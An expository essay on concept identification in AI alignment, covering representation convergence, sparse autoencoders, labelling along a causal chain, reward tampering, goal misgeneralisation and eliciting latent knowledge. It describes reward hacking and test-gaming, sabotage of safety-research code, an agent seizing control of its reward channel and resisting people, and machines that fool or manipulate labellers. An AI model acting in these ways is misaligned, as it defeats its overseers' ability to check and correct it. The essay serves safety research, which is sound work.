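Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to the world. Some similarity measures give higher scores to wider networks, even when the networks contain only random numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which for networks with 24 and 40 layers is the best of 960 comparisons.

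To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and calculated the scores again. This gave them a threshold τ that scores from mismatched data rarely exceed. They then converted each real score s into (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s was below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a score of 0.3 would become 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA, which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement.

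The second part of this conclusion may be too strong. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that correcting a best match over many layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers and prepared the data as Huh did, the trend in corrected CKA kept its original direction. They consider global convergence an open question.

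Networks may also be similar because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and takes this to mean that training made the models less alike. A high similarity score between two trained language models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same things, unless it is compared with the score for untrained models. This is less of a concern for Huh's shared neighbours, since shuffling the captions would remove the match between image and text but leave any similarity of design in place.

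#### How fine is the agreement?

With only 1,024 items, two models may agree on a neighbour just because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a car. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same model of car.

The overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the set of items to choose from grew to 15 million. The overlap between their nearest 1% of items stayed about the same, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours. The models grouped items into similar broad categories but differed in the details.

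Shi and colleagues object that some of this fall comes from scale, because the ten nearest items lie much closer in a larger collection, which makes the test harder. That is true, but on the same harder test, the overlaps within pairs of vision models and within pairs of language models remained between 0.35 and 0.62. The details are therefore consistent enough for two models of the same kind to match on them.

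Short captions might lower the agreement, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for the images in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories. Agreement improved as the captions got longer, but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that point, when models ranked all the distances between items, a vision model and a language model agreed only 51% to 58% as well as two vision models did. On CKA, a measure that mostly reflects the broadest distinctions, the figure was 83% to 92%.

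This difference between broad and fine agreement matters for identifying diamonds. A vision model might place a cut diamond near a piece of cut glass because they look alike, while a language model might place it near an uncut diamond because people describe both as diamonds. Both models could put all three objects in the same broad category but differ on which two are most similar.

#### Does more capability help?

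Huh and colleagues predicted that better language models would be more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues checked this with 55 language models, including many released after the original study. When they measured performance with tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models' similarity to the vision model DINOv2 levelled off. The upward trend partly continued on two older tests that are closer to predicting the next word.

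Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the captions were affecting the results. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, and measured how strongly each language model's overlap with DINOv3 correlated with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the short and often uninformative Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after an AI had summarised the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, which suggests that what captions mention matters more than how long they are. Overlap did not correlate significantly with scores on a test of arithmetic word problems, which makes sense because pictures contain little of the knowledge needed for that test.

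With good captions, separately trained vision and language models reached overlaps above 0.3. This was higher than for CLIP, a model trained specifically to match images with text, but well below the 0.5 or so for models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so they measured the broad kind of agreement that Koepke's team had also found. Their result shows that better language models still become more like vision models in this broad sense, but not that the finer disagreements are disappearing.

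Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that some of the mismatch between vision and language representations will persist at any scale. They report that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations, and they attribute this to the data rather than the models. They also connect the mismatch to the mistakes that vision-language models make on tasks people find easy. Models whose vision and language parts were better aligned made fewer such mistakes.

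A theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) suggests that the training method matters too. JEPAs are the family of networks that includes the V-JEPA video models. If two kinds of data are views of the same world, and the examples treated as related in training correspond to the same states of the world in both, the networks will learn the same representation, except that one may be a rotated version of the other. In the paper's measurements, a text network with 109 million parameters matched vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did.

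#### What would a perfect score show?

Two networks with an overlap of 1 might still not share individual concepts. Suppose one network represents the bench by s₁ and s₂, the amount of diamond and the brightness of the lamp, and another by their rotated mixtures u and v. A rotation doesn't change the distance between any two points, so every scene has the same neighbours in both networks. Shared neighbours, CKA and the theorem about JEPAs therefore don't distinguish the two networks. But s₁ increases only when there is more diamond, while u can increase just because the lamp is brighter.

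*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can assess whether representations converge without first specifying which differences between them count as harmless. For ontology identification, a rotation is harmless only if someone can identify the direction that represents diamonds. A few labelled examples might be enough to do this, and if two networks differed only by a rotation, applying that rotation to the labelled direction in one would give the matching direction in the other.

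### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

If two networks arrange things in the same way, we may be able to translate between them without any examples of matching items. For example, if two maps show the same five cities, but one has no names and is turned on its side, the distances between the cities are usually enough to work out which is which. They wouldn't be enough if the cities formed a regular pentagon.

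*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that translates between the embeddings of different text models. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent the meaning of a passage. The researchers trained vec2vec on one model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages, so it never received two embeddings of the same passage. Small networks convert each model's embeddings into a shared format and then into the other model's format. Training rewards translations that another network can't distinguish from genuine embeddings, that return the original when translated back, and that keep similar passages similar.

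Jha and colleagues tested the method by translating the embedding of a passage and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine embeddings belonged to the same passage. It did in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. For most pairs, this almost never happened without translation. However, three of the five models were nearly compatible without it, so the high scores for pairs of those three are little evidence that the method works.

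The method was much less reliable with unfamiliar text. When trained on questions and Wikipedia passages and then tested on hospital records, it found the right match every time for some pairs of models but only 1% of the time for another pair. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

Dar (2025) reports in *mini-vec2vec* that a simpler method worked as well as the original or better, with 60,000 examples instead of 2 million. The method sorts each model's embeddings into clusters, then matches clusters between models by comparing how similar each one is to the others in its own model. It then finds the rotation that best fits these matches and repeatedly refines it. If this result holds, the difference between these models is close to a rotation, which supports the idea that they organise meaning in nearly the same way.

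This is stronger evidence of convergence than a similarity score, because a translation has to get individual passages right. The result is also narrower, since all the models were trained on text for similar purposes, and in the main tests both sets of passages came from the same source. It doesn't show that the method would work between a camera-based model and a person, whose concepts nobody can record as a list of numbers. A more realistic use would be to transfer labels from a network researchers understand well to a similar one they don't. An embedding represents an entire passage, so even a good translation doesn't reveal which of the embedding's numbers, or which combination of them, means "diamond".

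### Features that depend on the random seed

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for individual concepts in a neural network. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the first one's internal activity at any moment as a sum of a few features from a long list. Many of these features seem to have a clear meaning, such as a particular city or a type of programming error.

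Training an autoencoder again on the same network can produce a different list of features, which suggests that the features are not the network's own concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activity from the same language model and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In one case, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They found the same problem in three language models, although an older type of autoencoder produced more consistent features than the newer type. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not as a complete list of what the network uses.

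The number of features an autoencoder learns also changes what those features are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's description of the network, so it had missed something. But a larger autoencoder isn't simply more complete, because its features aren't always the smallest units. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on the features, many split into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

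Paulo and Belrose used the same network each time and still got different lists, so these experiments don't show that different networks have different concepts. Requiring that only a few features be active at once is an added assumption, like those that make latents identifiable, but in practice it was too weak to single out one list. Two lists may also contain the same information in different combinations, as u and v do for s₁ and s₂. The differences are an immediate problem for people who want to locate a concept, because they might find a feature for "diamond" in one autoencoder but not in the next, even though the network had not changed.

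## Which concept does a set of labelled examples pick out?

A machine with good latents might need only a few labelled examples to learn which latent represents diamond. The owner puts stones in front of the camera one at a time, and a labeller watching the video presses a button whenever the stone is a diamond. Nobody has to define diamond or read the machine's model. But each label is the end of a causal chain. The diamond reflects light, the light produces a signal in the camera, and the signal leads the labeller to judge that the stone is a diamond. The machine could learn a concept of any link in this chain.

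| What happens | Diamond present? | Light like a diamond's? | Signal like a diamond's? | Labeller judges "diamond"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner shows a diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The owner shows a pebble | No | No | No | No |
| The owner shows a very good glass copy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone feeds a recording into the camera's cable | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone talks the labeller into accepting a pebble | No | No | No | Yes |

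Training examples that are all like the first two rows fit all four concepts perfectly. The diamond is the distal, or far, cause of the camera's reading. The light on the lens and the signal in the cable are proximal, or near, causes. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, points out that the owner wants to convey that something behind the pixels is a diamond, not that the arrangement of pixels is one. A machine that learned the concept as an arrangement of pixels could satisfy it with a picture.

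Animals face a similar ambiguity. *Nonverbal task learning* (Kunda, 2019) describes an orangutan that got the first item of a touchscreen task right. The goal was to choose by visual similarity, but the orangutan may have thought it was to touch that spot on the screen. One correct answer gave it no reason to prefer either idea.

### Counting the evidence

Suppose the concept "the signal looks like a diamond's" takes 10 fewer bits to describe than "there is a diamond". A learner that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, as AIXI does, starts out giving the signal concept 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the probability of the diamond concept. Suppose also that the labeller presses the wrong button 1% of the time. Whenever the two concepts agree about an example, they give its label the same probability, so the odds don't change. After 1,000 such examples, the odds are still 1,024 to 1 in favour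 of the signal concept.

Now the owner shows the machine a glass copy that looks like a diamond on camera, with the label "not diamond". This label has a probability of 0.99 under the diamond concept and 0.01 under the signal concept, so the odds shift toward the diamond concept by a factor of 99. The signal concept's lead falls to about 10 to 1. A second copy puts the diamond concept ahead by 9,801 to 1,024, or nearly 10 to 1, a reversal that a thousand ordinary examples couldn't produce.

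However, someone has to know that the copy is glass. The owner may have made it or tested it with an instrument that detects what the machine's camera can't. A labeller who only watches the video will press "diamond", which shifts the odds by a factor of 99 in the wrong direction. The owner can therefore supply these examples only for fakes that people can make or detect. A machine that becomes better than people at making fakes will eventually produce one that no example covers.

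*Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong* discusses a more hopeful plan, in which an AI first explores a simulated environment without labels and forms its own high-level concepts. People then show it a few examples of good bridges. But the true explanation of the examples is that people picked them, and the plan relies, in a sense, on the AI not being smart enough to learn that explanation.

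### Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* examines this question with a machine that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal. During training, one person places objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button when they see a strawberry there. After training, the machine could make a plastic strawberry that fools the second person, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button itself. Both would count as successes because the button gets pressed. In the title's metaphor, the strawberry is what people are pointing at and the button is the finger.

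Concepts further down the causal chain also tend to fit the labels better, because they account for the labeller's mistakes. In Arbital's example, the labeller slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button that labels a scarf as a strawberry. The concept "whatever causes the button to be pressed" fits this label better than "strawberry" does, because it can include the banana peel.

The strength of this effect depends on how many mistakes the labeller makes and how many extra bits the learner needs to model them. Suppose that "the labeller thinks it's a diamond" takes 20 more bits to describe than "diamond", which puts it behind by about a million to one. If the labeller mistakes one glass copy for a diamond, the odds shift by a factor of 99, and the diamond concept is still ahead by more than 10,000 to 1. If the labeller mistakes five, the odds shift by a factor of 99⁵, or about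 9.5 billion, and the labeller's opinion is now ahead by about 9,000 to 1. Clean labels therefore help a lot. But a machine that already has a detailed model of people for other purposes can refer to the labeller's opinion in very few bits. Arbital warns that the problem may appear only once the machine has such a model, after a long period in which it seemed to have learned the right concept.

One could forbid the machine to explain the labels through the labeller's mind or the force on the button, and require a simple, direct relation between the object and the label. But the machine might still learn the forbidden explanation indirectly, as a very complicated property of stones. For example, it could learn to look for a sparkle within certain limits, where the limits happen to match what fools the labeller. Arbital suggests that the problem may be manageable and offers several defences,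 such as capping the concept's complexity once the machine has learned it well enough. It also proposes a test in which a simulated labeller makes regular mistakes, the learner can press the button directly, and new ways of manipulating the labeller appear only after training.

### Diamonds as the causes of their pictures

Another approach is to specify diamond by its place in the causal chain. Arbital suggests that if programmers can read the causal structure of the machine's model, they might identify diamonds as "the causes of pictures of diamonds". The machine would look for whatever in its model produced the pictures in the training set. Its goal would be about that cause, so putting up a photograph would not achieve it.

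Each picture has many causes, including the lamp, the camera and the person who set up the shot. Pictures of glass can help rule out the lamp and the camera, because they are causes of those pictures too. Pictures of glass don't rule out the diamond's characteristic pattern of light, which is also a cause of every diamond picture. The programmers could tell the machine to go back two steps from the signal, past the light to the stone, but the right number of steps depends on how the machine divides up the causal chain. If its model has no separate variable for light, two steps back might be the diamond mine.

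Paul Christiano raised another objection, which Arbital records as "Christiano's hack". An advanced AI may come to believe that distant superintelligences run simulations of AIs like itself. Suppose it believes that 999 simulated machines and one real machine have exactly the same observations, and that it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. It then thinks there is a 99.9% chance that its diamond pictures come from a simulator's computer. "The cause of diamond pictures" would most likely refer to something inside that computer, and the simulators could choose what. They could do this without contacting the AI, as long as it predicts that they would run the simulations.

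This depends on several assumptions that may be false. The AI has to believe that such simulators exist, that they would find it worthwhile to simulate machines like itself, and that it should give each copy equal weight. Its owner could also tell it to ignore the possibility that it is simulated. This seems sensible, but the AI would need to identify the real Earth in its model and distinguish it from a simulated Earth that would look identical. The objection matters mainly because it shows that "the most probable cause" of an observation depends on everything the AI believes, including beliefs its owner never thought about.

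### How do thoughts refer to distant things?

Philosophers of mind have a similar problem with human thought, which they call the problem of distal content. They have to explain why a person's thought about a diamond is about the stone rather than the light that entered the eye or the activity of the optic nerve, although all of these helped to cause the thought.

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske proposed that a mental state gets its meaning from the information it carries. A state carries the information that there is a diamond if it occurs only when there is one. By this definition, the state could never be mistaken, since a state that glass also triggers would not carry that information. Dretske therefore tied meaning to a learning period, in which a teacher makes sure that the learner responds only to real diamonds. The state keeps its meaning after that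 period, so a learner who later responds to glass is making a mistake.

Jerry Fodor objected that a good glass copy would have triggered the same state during the learning period if the teacher had shown one. The state therefore carried only the information "diamond or good copy", even while the learner was making no mistakes. This is the disjunction problem, which closely resembles the problem with the 1,000 agreeing examples.

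Fodor's own solution, in *A Theory of Content* (1990), is to ask which causal connection depends on the other. Glass copies make people think "diamond" only because diamonds do. If diamonds stopped having this effect, copies would too, but people could learn to spot copies and still recognise diamonds. On Fodor's account, this one-way dependence makes the thought about diamonds. A critic can reply that diamonds affect us only through light, so the same test seems to make the thought about light. Fodor's answer was that no particular pattern of light is responsible. Diamonds can produce endlessly many patterns, and what these have in common is that diamonds produce them.

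Dretske gave a related answer in *Misrepresentation* (1986). He considered sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which steer them along the Earth's magnetic field and down into water free of oxygen, because oxygen is poisonous to them. The magnets could be said to indicate safe water, or only the direction of the field. Since the bacteria have just one kind of sensor, there is little reason to prefer the first reading. But when an animal detects the same thing by sight, smell and touch, and can learn new signs of it, no single proximal cause accompanies its internal state every time, while the distal cause, the thing itself, does.

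Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) instead explains what a signal represents by its function. A frog will snap at any small dark moving object, but on this kind of account its internal signal represents food, because catching food is why the mechanism survived. If training the diamond machine strengthened whatever earned the labeller's approval, the function of the resulting state may be to track that approval rather than the diamond. Dretske's answer is more useful to an engineer, because it suggests giving the machine many different ways to detect the diamond and adding new ones during training. The state could still represent the combined results of all these methods rather than the diamond, and a machine that controlled every method could fake those results.

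### An agent that tests what its reward measures

A reinforcement-learning agent can investigate the ambiguity for itself. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do so, with disastrous results.

Their example assumes a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the image as its reward. The agent could model its reward as the number on the box (the distal model) or as the number the camera records (the proximal model), and both models fit its past observations equally well. As Cohen and Hutter explain in an article for The Decoder, the agent can test them by placing a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches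 the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera records.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument.

**1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.** Cohen thinks difficult work requires this. For instance, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another must guess what scores points in each. In the best-known objection, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, and that the resulting network need not have reward as a goal or even represent it. The interviewer compares this to breeding dogs by picking the best of each litter. The dogs get better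 at the task without learning anything about the selection. Cohen replies that an agent that works out new tasks as it goes must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and that it can tamper with that observation. This is a good reply for agents that keep learning their goals, but not for a network whose goal is fixed by the end of training.

**2. The agent plans rationally and understands the value of information.** Suppose the agent expects an average reward per step of 0.6 from honest work and 1 from controlling the camera. It gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, and running the test would lose it at most one step's reward, which is 1. With N steps left, the test is worthwhile if 0.01 × 0.4 × N is greater than 1, which means N must be more than 250. Cohen says this assumption doesn't have to hold, since he has designed an agent that violates it.

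**3. The agent does not have a very large bias towards the distal model.** If the distal model were 30 bits simpler, the test in the same example would be worthwhile only for an agent with more than about 2.7 billion steps left. Cohen thinks that a chess program would have such a bias, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a model in which a computer on Earth evaluates the game and somebody could interfere with it. An agent that works with computers and cameras has to model them anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

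An interviewer suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to show the agent that the number on the paper isn't its real reward. Cohen replied that people would need a signal, such as a button, to tell the agent this, and that the agent could then switch to the model "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". This model is slightly more complicated, and he would like researchers to study whether many such steps could make the proximal model too complicated to consider.

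**4. The agent loses little by testing.** This fails for a myopic agent, one that cares only about its next few rewards, because an experiment would take up too much of the time it cares about. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour would take over the world. But the agent might gain by breaking the clock that ends the hour, so whoever sets the time limit has to consider how long that would take.

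**5. An agent with enough possible actions could gain control of its reward for good.**

**6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people if they tried to stop it.**

These last two assumptions explain why Cohen and Hutter expect a catastrophe and not just a useless machine. The agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so it would compete with us for all the available energy. The interviewer objected that powerful groups have tried to take over the world and failed, and that rival agents might hold each other back. Cohen expects rival agents to cooperate and leave people out. This part of the argument is the most speculative. The first four assumptions are enough to show that the agent would end up with a goal about the camera.

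Everitt and colleagues describe agents that would have no such incentive to tamper. One kind treats feedback as evidence about a fixed goal that it doesn't fully know. It gains nothing from faking the feedback, since it can't learn about the goal from a number it wrote itself. But its designers have to specify how honest feedback relates to the goal, which amounts to building in the distal model. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument is therefore strongest against agents that have to discover that relation themselves.

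### Goals that fit the training levels

Most existing agents don't run experiments to find out what their reward measures. They learn one of the goals that fit the reward in training, and pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

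Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward in CoinRun was correct at every step, and the coin was visible on the screen. Perfect labels therefore don't prevent the problem if the examples never separate the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, which fits the earlier calculation showing that a few informative examples can outweigh many ordinary ones.

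Langosco's team also found that agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze tended to choose a yellow gem over a red line, as if colour mattered more than shape. Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek followed this up in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task. The agents learned to detect the goal through one of the image's colour channels. The training examples did not determine which channel, so changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred.

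*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods that look for the informative examples when these are rare. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so an agent can do very well while failing on a few unusual levels. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the highest reward available and the reward it gets. The researchers used methods that look for levels with high regret and train on them more often. If a mouse has learned to go to the corner because the cheese is usually there, it will have high regret on a level with the cheese elsewhere, so it will be trained on that level more often.

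The researchers proved that an agent that nearly minimises its worst-case regret cannot misgeneralise in this way, while one that nearly maximises its average reward can. In their grid worlds, the regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but didn't always find the ideal policy. Minimising regret helps when the reward is right on the unusual levels, but it can't help with a glass copy that the labeller accepts, because the machine gets full reward for the copy and so has no regret.

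The same problem appears less directly in language models. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before. When the researchers kept the same code but changed the training requests so that users asked for flawed code for a class on security, the model almost never gave such answers. Without that explanation, the examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious". An updated version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported that some models gave such answers up to 50% of the time.

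*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) suggests why training selects the broader behaviour. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice. They could confine the bad behaviour to medicine only by penalising changes to the model's other answers. Without the penalty, training produced general bad behaviour, which fit the examples better for a given amount of change to the weights. This resembles the 10-bit advantage in the calculation above, although the researchers measured changes to a network rather than description length.

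In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to pass the automatic tests, a proximal measure of success, without solving the problems. It also began to misbehave elsewhere, and in one evaluation it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. The explanation changed what the model learned from cheating, but the model still cheated instead of solving the problems.

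None of these experiments meets the standard that Yudkowsky set in 2016. He asked for a learner that had a causal model of its environment, could form concepts at any level of that model, and could fool its own senses, yet still pursued only the real thing. The CoinRun agents could not create a fake coin, and the language models started with human concepts from their training text.

### Variety, sensors and caution

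Varied examples are the most reliable remedy when people know the right answers. They work less well against unfamiliar differences, because someone has to think of each difference, or a method has to find it, before the examples can cover it. An owner may include glass, zirconia and photographs but leave out a material that nobody has invented yet.

Additional sensors make faking harder, at least until the machine can fool them all, and they give the labeller more information. For example, a labeller with a hardness tester can correctly label a copy that looks perfect on camera. If the machine doesn't receive the tester's reading, it also has to look for a concept beyond the picture to explain the label. The owner might withhold some instruments' readings from the machine for this reason, though a capable machine may eventually infer that those instruments exist.

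The owner can also ask for a conservative concept, which covers only things very similar to the positive examples. Arbital describes a machine that would buy the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket that people used in training. The concept doesn't have to settle every philosophical question about strawberries. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* says that for a task like giving Sally a strawberry, it is enough to convey a local concept that separates edible strawberries from plastic or poisonous ones.

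A conservative diamond machine would obtain stones from the mines that supplied the training examples. It would avoid photographs and glass copies if its measure of similarity included how the stone came to be there. If the measure compared only the pictures, a perfect photograph would be the most conservative choice. The approach therefore needs a good measure of similarity, which again depends on the machine's latents. It also rules out good new ways of making diamond, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants as much diamond as possible.

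The agent that Cohen designed applies a similar caution to actions. It considers a range of plausible models and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. If the range is broad enough, some model will predict a low reward for any radically new plan, so the agent won't try it. Such an agent wouldn't tape a number over the camera, but it also wouldn't try most useful inventions.

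### Asking a person when the hypotheses disagree

The machine could ask about unclear cases instead of avoiding them. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Jessica Taylor and colleagues proposed that a system should detect cases that its training examples leave undecided and refer them to people, which they called inductive ambiguity identification. The machine would keep every concept that fits the examples, act when all the concepts agree, and ask when they don't. Arbital recommends this over maximising a weighted mix of the concepts, especially when the concepts call for different plans.

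Taylor and colleagues drew on a framework called "Knows What It Knows", in which a learner must either predict correctly or output "I don't know". If the learner has a finite list of concepts and people always answer correctly, each question eliminates at least one concept. With 1,000 concepts, the learner needs at most 999 questions, or about 10 if each question eliminates half of the remaining concepts. Of the four concepts in the diamond machine's causal chain, one correctly labelled glass copy eliminates the three wrong ones.

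The guarantee fails if the right concept isn't on the list or the answers are wrong. If the machine shows the labeller a glass copy and the labeller answers "diamond", the machine eliminates the concept its owner wanted. The three remaining concepts all count glass copies as diamonds, so the machine will never show the labeller another one. Allowing for errors in the labels would delay the elimination, but not prevent it if the labeller keeps mistaking the same copy for a diamond.

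Arbital points out that experiments on real objects favour the wrong concept more generally. Suppose the machine tests whether its goal is about what the labeller thinks or about the button. It can press the button itself when the labeller doesn't think there is a diamond. The button registers a success, which seems to confirm that only the button matters. But by pressing the button, the machine has interfered with the channel people meant to use to tell it the answer.

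An agent whose goal depends on the answers may also have a reason to influence them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* cites an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. It is rewarded when the user enters the password correctly, so it has an incentive to give the user the password instead. The paper defines an "uninfluenceable" learning process, which the agent cannot manipulate at all. Learning about the goal then works like ordinary Bayesian updating about a fact the agent can't change. Asking people questions is unlikely to meet this condition without special design, because people can be tricked, even by accident.

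The machine also has to identify the people it should ask. If its goal refers to its programmers, "programmer" is another concept it must identify in its model. Arbital gives the example of a machine that expects programmers to be made of carbon atoms but finds only quantum fields.

Asking about described cases may work better than asking about real ones. The machine could ask whether a glass stone that looked like a diamond to everyone who examined it would count as a diamond. The owner can answer correctly without being able to recognise such a stone, and the machine gains nothing by making a fake first. Arbital suggests this kind of explicit communication, or detailed descriptions of a hypothetical case from several points of view. The stone's appearance can then no longer fool the owner, but a description that leaves out that the stone is glass still can.

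## Can the AI be asked about the thing in human terms?

A description can mislead a diamond's owner by leaving out that the diamond has been replaced with glass. The AI that wrote the description may have this information, so the owner could ask it. Christiano and colleagues called the problem of getting an AI to answer from the information it has "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. If it were solved, people could ask "Is the diamond still there?" in ordinary English and rely on the answer, without having to find how the AI's world model represents the diamond.

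### The vault and the reporter

The example in Christiano and colleagues' report is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. People can watch the room through a camera, but the actuators are too complicated for them to control, so an AI operates the vault. Like the planner described earlier, the AI picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. A part of the AI called the predictor makes these predictions from the video so far and a possible sequence of actions.

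Actions that let a robber swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera can look as good on camera as actions that keep robbers out. But if a predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the real one is gone, its calculations must represent the trick somewhere. The proposal is to add a reporter, a part of the network that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions about them. If the reporter answered "no" when asked whether the diamond was still on the pedestal, people could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

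People can't train the reporter on the hard cases, because they don't know the right answers. They can train it on easy ones, for instance by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will learn to answer truthfully in general. But two different kinds of reporter would get every easy question right. The direct translator answers according to the AI's own world model. The human simulator gives the answer a person would give after watching the video.

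### Two Bayes nets

To compare the two reporters precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the person and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets. These are networks of variables, called nodes, connected by arrows, like Yudkowsky's example of a transparent prior. The person's net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have no such node, and instead have a node for every point in space that records what is there.

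The direct translator goes through those nodes, finds the diamond, and works out which of the person's options covers its location. The human simulator doesn't use the nodes. It repeats the person's reasoning using only the actions and the video, including the predicted part.

Suppose the person thinks that thieves take the diamond on 1% of nights, that 1% of thieves leave a convincing picture of it behind, and that an untouched diamond always shows up on camera. After seeing a diamond on video, the person puts the probability of theft at 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.99), or about 1 in 10,000. The human simulator therefore answers that the diamond is safe, even if the predictor's own net gives theft a probability close to 1.

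A real network would be much messier than a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that a training method shouldn't fail just because the predictor works in this simple way, and that they see no reason messiness would make honesty easier.

### Better training data

Their research method is a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. One consistent counterexample defeats a proposal, even if the situation is unlikely. This is a strict standard, so a defeated proposal might still work in practice.

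The builder could start by looking for labels that a human simulator would get wrong. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that the observer doesn't think of. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this example wrong. But a reporter could learn to reason better than the observer while still using only human concepts. It would check all hundred flaws and get the example right, and it would still miss an attack based on a property of transistors that no person knows about.

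The builder could next use AI assistants to teach people about transistors. Christiano and colleagues find a problem with this even if the assistants are perfectly safe and honest. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The predictor could therefore rely on information that people couldn't learn without using much more computing power than its training took. Christiano and colleagues would not count such a method as a solution, because they want one that needs little more computing power than the original AI.

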